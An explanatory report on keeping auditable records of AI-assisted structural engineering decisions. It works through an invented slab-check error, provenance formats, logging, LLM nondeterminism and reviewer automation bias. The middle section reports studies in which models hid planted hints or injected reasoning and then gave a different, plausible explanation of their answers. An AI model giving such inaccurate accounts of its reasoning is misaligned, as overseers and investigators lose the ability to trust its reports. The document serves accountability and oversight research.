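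*The PROV Data Model*, part of the documentation for a software library called prov, describes a PROV record as someone's account of what happened, not an absolute truth. Two people can give conflicting accounts, and both are valid PROV. The standard lets each person or firm put its statements in a named bundle with its own author and date. The two sets of minutes from the Miami bridge meeting would be separate bundles. Software that merged them into one account would erase the differences between them, which are the most revealing thing about them.

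*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, which was not designed for language models, to record the prompt, the model, each call to the model and the response. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a language model helps choose the print settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so a single error can spread through the rest of the part. With linked records, an engineer could ask where an error came from and which later layers it affected. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the example is evidence that the format can describe such decisions, but not that it catches errors in practice.

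### The fields

The table lists the fields of a full record. Software can fill four of them alone, people must fill another four, and the remaining five need both.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and its place in the design | To find the part of the building, and the stage of its life, that the decision covers | Software for the location, a person for the stage |
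| Requirement or code clause | To know which test the design had to pass | Person |
| Inputs with revision numbers | To see whether they were current | Software |
| AI system, version and settings | To repeat the run and find other work by the same version | Software |
| Instruction given | To tell a bad request from a bad answer | Software |
| Output as received | To see what the reviewer had, including any warnings | Software |
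| Changes made to it | To separate the engineer's work from the AI system's | Software for the changes, a person for the reasons |
| Checks and their results | To learn what each check covered | Software for automatic checks, a person for the rest |
| Options rejected | To learn what else the team considered, and why they ruled it out | Person |
| Known doubts and dissent | To find out who had noticed a problem | Person |
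| Reviewer, competence and authority | To judge whether the reviewer could have caught the error | Software for the name, a person for the rest |
| Sign-off with its scope | To identify who answers for the decision, and for how much of it | Person |
| Later changes and links to affected decisions | To find other work that needs checking | Software for the links, a person to judge whether they matter |

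The fields that software fills in are mostly enough to repeat a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many logs record no more than this, so a reader can't judge whether the process was appropriate, for example whether the right data was available. Anyone who repeated the invented slab check from such a log would get 0.63 MPa every time and might find the agreement reassuring.

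For the AI fields, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the exact input, the settings and any estimate of uncertainty. It also lists the rule that turned the output into a decision and the action that followed, which are easier to forget. If a firm had a rule that columns passing the assistant's check could skip the second engineer's review, for example, an investigator would want to see that rule.

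The AI system's output and the engineer's decision should be separate entries. If an engineer corrects a draft calculation and saves only the corrected version, nobody can later tell which mistakes the assistant made. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes separate entries for software development, where the human entry gives the decision, the person's authority, the policy they applied and their reasons. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) also records the time between the system's output and the person's action, which may indicate how closely the person reviewed the output.

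The record should define the scope of the sign-off more carefully than is usual, because people tend to read words such as "accepted" and "checked" too broadly. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) derives ten questions for a decision record from what a reader needs to explain a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Most overlap with the questions from the accidents, but two are new: what the decision does *not* establish, and what must stay true for it to hold.

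The second of these has a numerical answer for the invented slab. With the other inputs unchanged, the column passes without shear reinforcement only if the effective depth is at least 340 mm. At 360 mm, it passes only if the load is at most about 1,310 kN. If the engineer had written "valid for effective depths of 340 mm or more" beside the sign-off, anyone who later handled the drawing could easily have spotted the problem.

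### What physical design adds

Most proposals for AI records come from people who work with data and software. Records for structures need some extra information, because the numbers describe physical objects that may differ from their drawings.

The first addition is a unit and a definition for every quantity. In the invented example, revision C shows a slab 300 mm thick with an effective depth of 260 mm, because the centre of the steel lies 40 mm below the surface. If the record gives only "depth: 300", someone could use the thickness where the calculation needs the effective depth.

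The record should also include the loads, how the engineer combined them and the construction stage they apply to. The 1,200 kN in the slab check came from a computer model of the whole frame, so the record should identify that model and its version. FIGG's mistake with the clamping force in Miami was in how it combined the loads.

Computer model results need evidence that they are accurate enough to use. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) used an AI system to write a program that generated the shape of an aircraft wing part. The shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and conventional software then calculated the stresses. The highest stress counted in the test for the flange, a main strip of the part, was 246.5 MPa, just over half the metal's yield stress of 469 MPa.

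Those two numbers alone would suggest a comfortable pass, but the same stress had been 182.6 MPa on a coarser mesh, which divides the shape into fewer pieces. The difference was 26% of the finer result, above the 5% limit Tan had set beforehand, so the software withheld a pass and referred the result to an engineer. The peak was also in a place not foreseen in the stress rule, near the tip where the load entered the model. For a result like this, the record should give the mesh sizes, the change in stress between them, the limit and when it was set, and where the peak occurred. Tan designed, ran and judged this study alone, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it would catch a real problem.

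The record should also state the tolerance the engineer assumed, because builders cannot place steel exactly where the drawing shows it. Even if 360 mm had been the right depth for the invented slab, fixing the steel 20 mm too low would have used up the whole margin. Once the contractor has taken site measurements, the record should link to them.

Finally, the record should link decisions through physical quantities. *RocketAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent for designing rocket thrust chambers. Its records link each requirement to the design values it limits, then to the files that use those values, the evidence about them and the resulting decision. When a value changes, the system can trace the affected outputs without changing unrelated records. For the tower, changing the slab depth on one floor would flag that floor's column checks but not the roof beams.

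### Approvals, waivers and attestations

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for recording events in the life of a language model, from its training data to its everyday use. Each record includes an identifier, time, system, actor and event type, along with the model, dataset and deployment (the installed copy in use), and has space for other details. Hashes, short fingerprints computed from each entry, make tampering detectable.

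The format suits its purpose but covers little of the slab decision. The drawing revision, the code clause, the units and the result would all go under "details", where a program cannot reliably find them. Rejected options, doubts and the reviewer's competence also lack their own fields. To fill such gaps, Ojewale and colleagues let each sector add a profile, a list of extra required fields and rules. A profile for structural engineering could require a revision number for every drawing and an approval before anyone releases a reinforcement drawing.

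Their treatment of human decisions is more directly useful, because it separates three acts that engineers often cover with the same signature:

- An approval authorises something. Sign-off on the slab check is one.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. A manager might let the contractor order steel before a second engineer has finished checking.
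- An attestation vouches for a fact, for example that revision B is the current drawing.

Each event records the person, their reason or statement, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. In Miami, Louis Berger's letters certifying the bridge plans were attestations. If they had referred to the firm's analysis files, a reader could have found that the model left out the joints. In the invented example, the engineer approved the result without vouching for the drawing. Requiring a separate attestation for the drawing would have raised the key question of whether it was reliable.

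Ojewale and colleagues say that an audit trail shows the order of events, not their causes. The trail for the slab would show an AI run on 9 March and an approval on 10 March. It would not show whether the engineer relied on the assistant's answer or had already decided that the column was fine, so the record needs the engineer's own reasons.

### A completed record

The record below and the slab it describes are invented. The example is an honest record of a wrong decision, shown as the record stood when the contractor poured the concrete.

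| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and its place in the design | No shear reinforcement at column D4, level 12. Covers the finished building, not loads during construction |
| Requirement or code clause | Eurocode 2, first generation, clause 6.4.4: punching shear without shear reinforcement |
| Inputs with revision numbers | Drawing S-112 revision B: slab 400 mm thick, effective depth 360 mm, column 400 × 400 mm, 1% reinforcement, concrete strength 35 MPa. Frame model version 8: load 1,200 kN. Engineer's instruction: factor of 1.15 for uneven load |
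| AI system, version and settings | Firm's design assistant, model version 4.1, standing instructions version 7, access to the project folder |
| Instruction given | "Check column D4 at level 12 for punching shear. Use a factor of 1.15 for uneven load." |
| Output as received | Stress 0.63 MPa, resistance 0.69 MPa, no shear reinforcement needed. Full reply attached; it names revision B |
| Changes made to it | None |
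| Checks and their results | Repeated the arithmetic by hand and got the same figures. Did not open the drawing |
| Options rejected | Shear reinforcement at every column: slower to build, and unnecessary on these figures |
| Known doubts and dissent | Assumed the assistant had read the current drawing. Nobody objected to the result |
| Reviewer, competence and authority | J. Marsh, chartered structural engineer, authorised to approve slab checks |
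| Sign-off with its scope | J. Marsh, 10 March, 16:20. Covers this column only. Valid for effective depths of 340 mm or more and loads up to 1,310 kN |
| Later changes and links to affected decisions | No later changes. Linked to reinforcement drawing R-212 and nine other column checks that used revision B |

Suppose the firm had instead written "AI used; checked by engineer". The next table compares how an investigator could answer ten questions using each record. The investigator also has the structural model and the drawing register, which lists every drawing revision and its date.

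| Question | Completed record (invented) | "AI used; checked by engineer" |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be a record, and is there one? | Yes, for column D4 | There is a record, but of which column? |
| What did the team decide, and for which stage? | No shear reinforcement in the finished building | Not stated |
| Which inputs, and were they current? | Revision B; the register shows that revision C had replaced it | Not stated |
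| Who or what carried out each step? | The assistant calculated; J. Marsh reviewed and approved | An unknown AI system and an unnamed engineer |
| What other results were there, and why did the team reject them? | No conflicting results; one design option, with the reason against it | Not stated |
| What did each check cover? | The arithmetic, not the drawing | "Checked" |
| Could the checker have found the error? | Probably, by opening the drawing; time available unknown | Impossible to tell |
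| What warnings came up? | The reply named revision B, and nobody acted on it | Not stated |
| Who accepted the result, and what had they looked at? | J. Marsh, who had repeated the arithmetic; how much of the reply Marsh read is unknown | Not stated |
| What changed later, and did anyone check again? | Nothing after sign-off; nine other checks need attention | Not stated |

From the completed record, a reader can directly find the error and nine other columns that may share it. The record does not fully show how much time Marsh had or how much of the reply Marsh read, so those points need separate evidence of the review. The short record does not fully answer any of the questions. It is arguably worse than no record, because someone looking for missing records would count this column as done.

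Making every field compulsory would not solve the problem. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran them through a standard check of a record's structure. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including records with blank answers. A stricter check can reject blanks, but it cannot distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase, and stock phrases are common in practice. Brandes also examined 25 real notices in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content, as EU law requires. In 18, no written explanation gave a reason the content fell under the rule. A language model graded the notices and Brandes checked the grading, so the exact count is uncertain.

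Checking the record alone cannot show that it is true. If Marsh had written "compared with the current drawing" without making the comparison, the record would have looked better but misled the investigator. A record can be truthful and complete even when the decision is wrong, and this record lets someone find the mistake because it is both.

### Sharing records between firms

The hypothetical slab decision involves at least four organisations: the engineering firm, the assistant's supplier, the contractor and the client. None will want to hand over all its records. The engineering firm's prompts may reveal its methods, and the supplier's logs may contain other customers' data.

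Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each organisation keep its own detailed log and share a summary with a signed pointer. The pointer identifies the log and the entry, and the signature shows who issued it. The summary contains a few non-sensitive fields, such as version numbers and file hashes. If an investigator later obtains the full entry, they can use the hash to confirm that it has not changed since the organisation shared the summary.

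For the slab, the division might look like this:

| Organisation in the invented example | Shares | Keeps, with a pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | The decision, main inputs with drawing revisions, limits of the sign-off | Prompts, full replies, review notes |
| AI supplier | Model version, dates of updates, known faults | Server logs, details of how it trained the model |
| Contractor | Measured position of the steel, concrete test results, questions from site | Prices, staff records |
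| Client | The summaries and pointers, as part of the golden thread | Its own commercial advice |

The revision used for the check is the most useful item in the record and one of the least sensitive. The contractor already has revision C, so the engineering firm reveals nothing confidential by telling it that the check used revision B. A site engineer who read "effective depth 360 mm, from revision B" while preparing to pour a 300 mm slab would have good reason to stop and ask.

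Hashing is a poor way to hide a value that has few plausible alternatives. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* lets firms record a hash in place of a sensitive input. This can work for a long document, but a slab depth has only a few hundred plausible values, and anyone could hash each one until they found a match. Firms should either share such a number or leave it out.

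The firms also need to agree on names. If the contractor files the engineer's drawing S-112 revision B under its own number, an investigator would see two drawings where there is one. PROV has a relation for linking two descriptions of the same thing, but someone has to add the link.

A pointer is useless if the record it points to no longer exists. The contract should therefore state how long each firm will keep its records, who may open them and in what circumstances, and who takes them over if the firm closes. Ojewale and colleagues mention a neutral party that would run a shared ledger of events from several organisations. For a tall building, the client could pay for this, though the ledger would then depend on one more company staying in business.

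Records held by different firms also help an investigator check whether an account is true. A firm that writes the only record of its work can leave things out, and nobody can tell from that record. If another company runs the drawing register, the engineering firm cannot quietly change the date of revision C. In the door plug investigation, Spirit's record of fitting the bolts served this purpose.

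## Recording what the AI did

Years after the slab check in the invented example, an investigator could still interview J. Marsh, the engineer who approved it. The AI assistant's part would be harder to reconstruct, because the supplier may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model can answer the same request differently. So the firm has to save the details of each run as it happens.

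### What to save during the run

The table lists what the event log must capture while the assistant is working. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for example to open a file or run a calculation.

| What to save | Why it is hard to recover later | Invented slab check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The supplier may update or withdraw the model behind a product name | Model version 4.1 |
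| Standing instructions | Firms edit them and may overwrite the old text | Full text of version 7 |
| Files retrieved | The folder changes, and the same search can return different files | Drawing S-112 revision B, with its hash |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | A tool's name does not show which values went in or came out | Opened S-112 and read an effective depth of 360 mm |
| Settings as sent | A default may have replaced the setting the firm intended | Temperature, maximum length of reply |
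| Raw reply | Other software may shorten or reinterpret it before anyone reads it | The whole reply, which names revision B |

A product name often fails to identify a model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) lists one of its tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a dated name, but lists GPT-4.1 only as "gpt-4.1". A record with an undated name should at least include the date of the run, as that list does. The paper also reports using a setting designed for a newer model, and the researchers could not tell from their logs whether it had any effect.

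The software should save the settings from the request it actually sent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes a test program meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random the replies are). The program left this setting out of its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. A log copied from the test plan would have wrongly listed Claude's temperature as 0.3. The researchers found the error by auditing the program's source code.

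Saving the raw reply also guards against mistaking a software default for the AI's answer. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a program read each agent's reply and stored a one-word decision. If it found no valid decision, it stored a default such as "investigate", and the records did not distinguish these defaults from real answers. If the invented firm's software had used "no shear reinforcement needed" as its default, a garbled reply would have looked like a pass. The logs in *Replayable Financial Agents* also kept tool names but did not consistently keep the tools' inputs and results.

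Retrieved files need their own entries because search results can vary too. *ContextNest* (2026) reports a test of 50 queries, each repeated 20 times on the same 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but with a common method that searches by meaning, two sets of results for the same query had on average only 61% of their documents in common, and only 21% for the worst query. The invented project folder held both revisions of the slab drawing, so repeating the search might have returned revision C, and the original error would then have seemed impossible.

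### Why rerunning the prompt is no substitute

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same reply.

In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same request, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

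The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Two nearly equal probabilities may then swap places, so that the model picks a different token and the rest of the reply follows from it. The reply to an engineer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the engineer's firm has no way to record. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

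The amount of variation depends on the model and the settings. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), two small models given identical requests at a temperature of zero produced different replies in about 24% and 9% of runs. At 0.7, nearly every run produced a new reply. Many of these differences are only in wording, and overall scores can be quite steady. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question test in which the best and worst totals differed by only 13 questions.

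Runs with nearly the same total score can still differ on individual answers, and an investigator usually cares about one answer. Two of those six runs got 1,200 and 1,199 questions right, but the scores for each type of question show that at least five answers had changed between right and wrong. Newer models also vary. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and on one measure GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical rounds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on tokens the model is almost certain to choose or reject, but a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer is therefore least likely to repeat when the model's choice between tokens was close.

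Firms that run a model on their own computers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, free software for running language models. A firm that uses a supplier's online service depends on the supplier to offer such an option and to keep the old model available.

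Reruns can still show what a system tends to do. Suppose an investigator repeats the invented slab check 30 times and the assistant picks the current drawing every time. The assistant could still pick the old one in up to about 10% of runs, because a 10% error rate would produce 30 correct runs in a row about 4% of the time. Even with more reruns, the investigator would need the log for 9 March to establish which drawing the assistant used that day.

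### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Researchers have tested whether this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and the results are mostly discouraging. An investigator who reads it as the assistant's rationale may therefore be misled.

One method is to put an answer in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which models usually adopted the planted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem.

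Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation left out part of the method the model had used.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models 50 questions for which more than 99% of normal replies contained a predictable item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's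 name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| Model | Still listed the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Gave the inserted reason when asked (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The models usually followed the inserted reasoning, so the reasoning text does influence the answer and is worth saving. But their later explanations mostly left it out and gave a more respectable-sounding reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The test used opinion questions and artificial sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to engineering. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to file an AI assistant's explanation, given after a failure, as evidence of why it did something.

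Even when reasoning affects an answer, a reader may not be able to tell which part mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models from each step of their reasoning, 50 times per step, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and then looked for a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to identify the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. If the invented assistant had written "let me confirm the slab depth", that line would be poor evidence that it had confirmed the depth.

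Changing the input is a better test of what drove an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of computer code, getting the range of a random number wrong in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which made no difference to the arithmetic, the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names. An investigation like this costs $1 to $2 in computing fees. For the slab, an investigator could add "superseded" to the file name of revision B and count how often the assistant still used it. The result would not prove what happened on 9 March, but it might help the firm prevent a repeat.

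In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank evidence about AI agents as an auditor would, placing the agent's own reasoning last, below logs, reruns and records from outside parties. They call that reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". The studies they reviewed recorded it more often than any other kind of evidence, and none recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

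The firm should therefore file a model's reasoning as part of its output and label it. For the invented slab, the label could read "Reasoning text from model version 4.1, 9 March. Nobody has tested whether it reflects how the model reached its answer." The label should also state whether the text is complete, because suppliers of closed models often withhold the full version. The rationale field should contain only the engineer's reasons. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, put reasoning in a decision journal with the input sources and the resulting actions. That is convenient, but without a label a later reader could easily assume all three are equally reliable.

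The text is still worth keeping because it may contain a caveat missing from the final answer or the name of a file that the assistant should not have opened. Barez and colleagues also recommend continuing to use it for communication and monitoring.

### Agents that take hundreds of steps

Long runs are even harder to repeat. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that if each choice an agent makes has at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way again, the chance that two runs of *n* choices match throughout is at most *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 99%, two runs of 200 choices would match at most 13% of the time, and two runs of 500 choices less than 1%. If conventional software, which always does the same thing, made 150 of the 200 choices, the limit would rise to 61%.

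Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, so it matters how they differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87, but the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word. The models were not the newest at the time, and they ran at a temperature of 1.0.

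Agents that varied their inputs were no more likely to fail at these tasks. It rarely matters in an office whether an agent searches for "Alice" or "alice", but in a slab check, entering 360 mm or 260 mm matters because one of those values leads to an unsafe floor. A log that records only tool names would make the two checks look identical, since both use the same tool.

A complete log of a long run can also be too long to use. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs involving several agents, in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. Suppose an agent checks all 400 columns of the tower in one run and logs 3,000 steps. An investigator would need to go straight from the result for column D4 to the steps that produced it, so each entry should identify the column and the earlier step that supplied its data.

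Conventional software can then turn the log into a one-page summary listing the files opened and their revisions, the calculations run, any errors or retries, and any point where a person stepped in. The agent should not write this summary, because it would then be another of the agent's accounts of its own behaviour. Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, so a reviewer with little time should probably start there. For the slab, those steps would include choosing the drawing.

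### A wind turbine foundation designed by AI

Logs like these have already helped a design team answer an outside reviewer. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. A language model turned written requirements into a specification and selected which engineering program to run next. One program searched for an efficient overall shape, another adjusted the sizes of the parts, and a third simulated the turbine in wind and waves. If a program failed or a result violated a limit, the system changed the inputs and tried again.

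A separate scoring program rated each candidate for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The system could stop only when a design scored at least 85 out of 100 overall and 60 in every category. The best design scored 91. It used 8.1% less steel and cost 8.1% less per unit of power than TuQiang, a 20 MW design that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years.

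The team submitted this design to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. Its panel asked three rounds of questions:

- The first round covered the reasoning behind the design and its basic stability.
- The second covered strength and fatigue.
- The third covered the moorings and how the structure would behave in extreme conditions.

The system had saved event logs, a list of file hashes and the input files for the engineering programs. Yu and colleagues report that they could trace each question to the exact step that had produced the result. They write that this was "substantially accelerating the response cycle", which is plausible, but they give no response times and no comparison with a project that lacked such logs.

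The logs were not sufficient on their own, so the team also supplied further analyses and revised the design before the society granted approval in principle. This approval means the concept meets the relevant rules and can go forward to detailed design. The design still needs final approval, and the foundation still needs inspection during fabrication and has not yet been tested at sea. The account comes from the system's developers, two of whom also had leading roles on TuQiang. The team submitted no low-scoring design for comparison, so this one approval does not show that a score of 85 predicts success.

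### Results that anyone can rerun

The most useful lesson from the case is that anyone with the saved input files can reproduce the system's strength calculation but can't reproduce the language model's choices in the same way. The engineering programs are deterministic, so the same version gives the same result from the same inputs. In one place, Yu and colleagues also describe the system's recovery from failures as deterministic, because it draws on a fixed set of corrections, but they acknowledge in the limitations that random sampling affects its higher-level decisions. For regulatory work, they recommend running the whole process several times with different seeds and fixing the version of every tool.

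The invented assistant could work similarly, finding the inputs and passing them to a short conventional program containing the Eurocode formulas. Years later, an investigator could enter the saved values and get 0.63 and 0.69 MPa again, which would rule out an arithmetic error and make the inputs the likely source of the mistake. The investigator still couldn't reproduce the assistant's choice of revision B, so the log would need to include the file's name and hash and the time the assistant opened it.

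This approach works best where an accepted formula or simulation exists. It helps less with decisions such as which load cases to consider or whether a wall is stiff enough to count as a support. For those decisions, the record depends on the log of the AI system's proposals and on the engineer's own reasons.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out broader expectations in guidance published in July 2026, after a meeting on AI safety in Singapore. One of its ten principles for AI agents is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers of agents should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Firms that use agents should adapt the logging to their work, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. If several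 agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their logs consistent.

The wind foundation's logs meet much of this. They cover tool calls, changed parameters, error codes and versions of the geometry, and the hashes would expose a later change to a file. The saved input files go further than the guidance, which does not require results that an outsider can rerun. But Yu and colleagues do not list prompts or the model's reasoning among their records, so an auditor might be able to see that the system changed a dimension but not what the model had received or written beforehand.

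Under the guidance, reasoning logs should also show how retrieved information influenced a decision. Experiments by Hao, Du and their colleagues suggest that such logs often can't do this. For the slab, the logged value of 360 mm and its source are stronger evidence than any sentence the assistant wrote about the drawing. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish stories that justify a result afterwards from explanations that someone can test.

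An engineering firm that buys its AI assistant has to rely on the developer for most of these logs. Before signing the contract, the firm should run a sample check and try to export the record. If the export contains only the chat, the firm cannot find out which files the assistant opened.

### AI use that leaves no log

All of this assumes that the engineer used a system the firm can log. Suppose instead that Marsh, in the invented example, typed the column's details into a chatbot on a personal phone and copied the answer into a calculation sheet. The firm would have no log of the exchange, and the sheet would look like Marsh's own work. The sheet could mislead an investigator in the same way as a golden thread record that names only the engineer.

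Some unlogged use is less deliberate. Engineers may overlook the AI features built into their usual design software, or not know that the software's supplier keeps no record the firm can obtain. Staff may also avoid the approved assistant because it is slow, or because they expect managers to judge them by its logs.

An empty log is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI. As with the door plug, finding a missing record requires a second source. The firm could compare its calculation files with the assistant's log and ask about any check that has neither a logged run nor visible working. Some of these will be ordinary hand calculations. Blocking outside chatbots on office computers helps a little, but people can still use them on their phones and may become less willing to admit it.

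Asking the engineer directly is more useful. A form for approving a calculation could include the question "Did you use any AI system that this log does not cover?" An engineer who answered yes would attach the prompt, the full reply, the name of the product and the date. This record is weaker than an automatic log, since the engineer might leave something out and the screen may not show the exact model version. But an investigator could see from it that an AI system was involved, and the firm could redo the check.

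Engineers will answer honestly only if doing so is safe and quick. In a just culture, the firm would recheck the work when an engineer promptly declares using AI, and would discipline only people who conceal it. If many engineers declare the same outside tool, the firm should find out what that tool does better than the approved one and consider buying a version whose use can be logged.

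## Recording what people checked and accepted

In the invented slab record, the line "J. Marsh, 10 March, 16:20" shows that someone using Marsh's account approved the check at that time, but it is weak evidence that Marsh reviewed anything. The Boeing inspector's sign-off at Renton was genuine, but she had not looked at the aircraft. To judge a review, an investigator needs to know what the reviewer checked, what they checked it against, and under what conditions.

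### Kinds of review

Engineers use the word "checked" for at least four different activities, which can give different results for the same slab.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | Result for the invented slab |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judges whether the output looks right | Passes, because 360 mm is a plausible depth |
| Checking against sources | Compares the inputs with the original documents | Fails, because the current drawing gives 260 mm |
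| Recalculating independently | Works out the answer again by another route | Passes if the depth comes from the superseded drawing, fails if it comes from the current one |
| Testing | Changes an input, or tries a case with a known answer | Shows that the column fails below 340 mm, but not which depth is right |

Recalculation doesn't test the inputs if the checker reuses them, though it sounds like the most thorough of these checks. Marsh repeated the arithmetic by hand with the assistant's inputs, so the answer came out the same and seemed to confirm the result. Comparing the depth with the current drawing would test that input, but it would not reveal a wrong formula.

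The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* asks for reviewers who confirm that a number falls within the expected range, but who also understand the assumptions behind it and notice when something is missing.

A short form can make the reviewer state which kind of review took place. Marsh's invented answers might have read as follows.

| Question | Invented answer |
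|---|---|
| Did you form your own view before seeing the output? | No |
| How much of the output did you read? | The result and the calculation, not the list of files |
| Which inputs did you compare with a source, and which revision did you open? | None |
| What did you recalculate, and where did your inputs come from? | Stress and resistance, from the assistant's inputs |
| What did you test? | The smallest depth and largest load that would pass |
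| What did you leave unchecked? | Whether the drawing was current |

The form must accept "none" as an answer, or people will learn to write something else. The firm can then decide how to respond to a "none", for example by holding back the reinforcement drawing.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when better evidence is available. Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received suggestions with deliberate errors in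 three of the six cases.

The doctors given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the three cases where the second group received sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped, but the course clearly did not eliminate the harm from flawed suggestions.

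*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate across a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but wrong advice could not have done harm in many of the 560, so the rate among the rest must be higher. The overall rate stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

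Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

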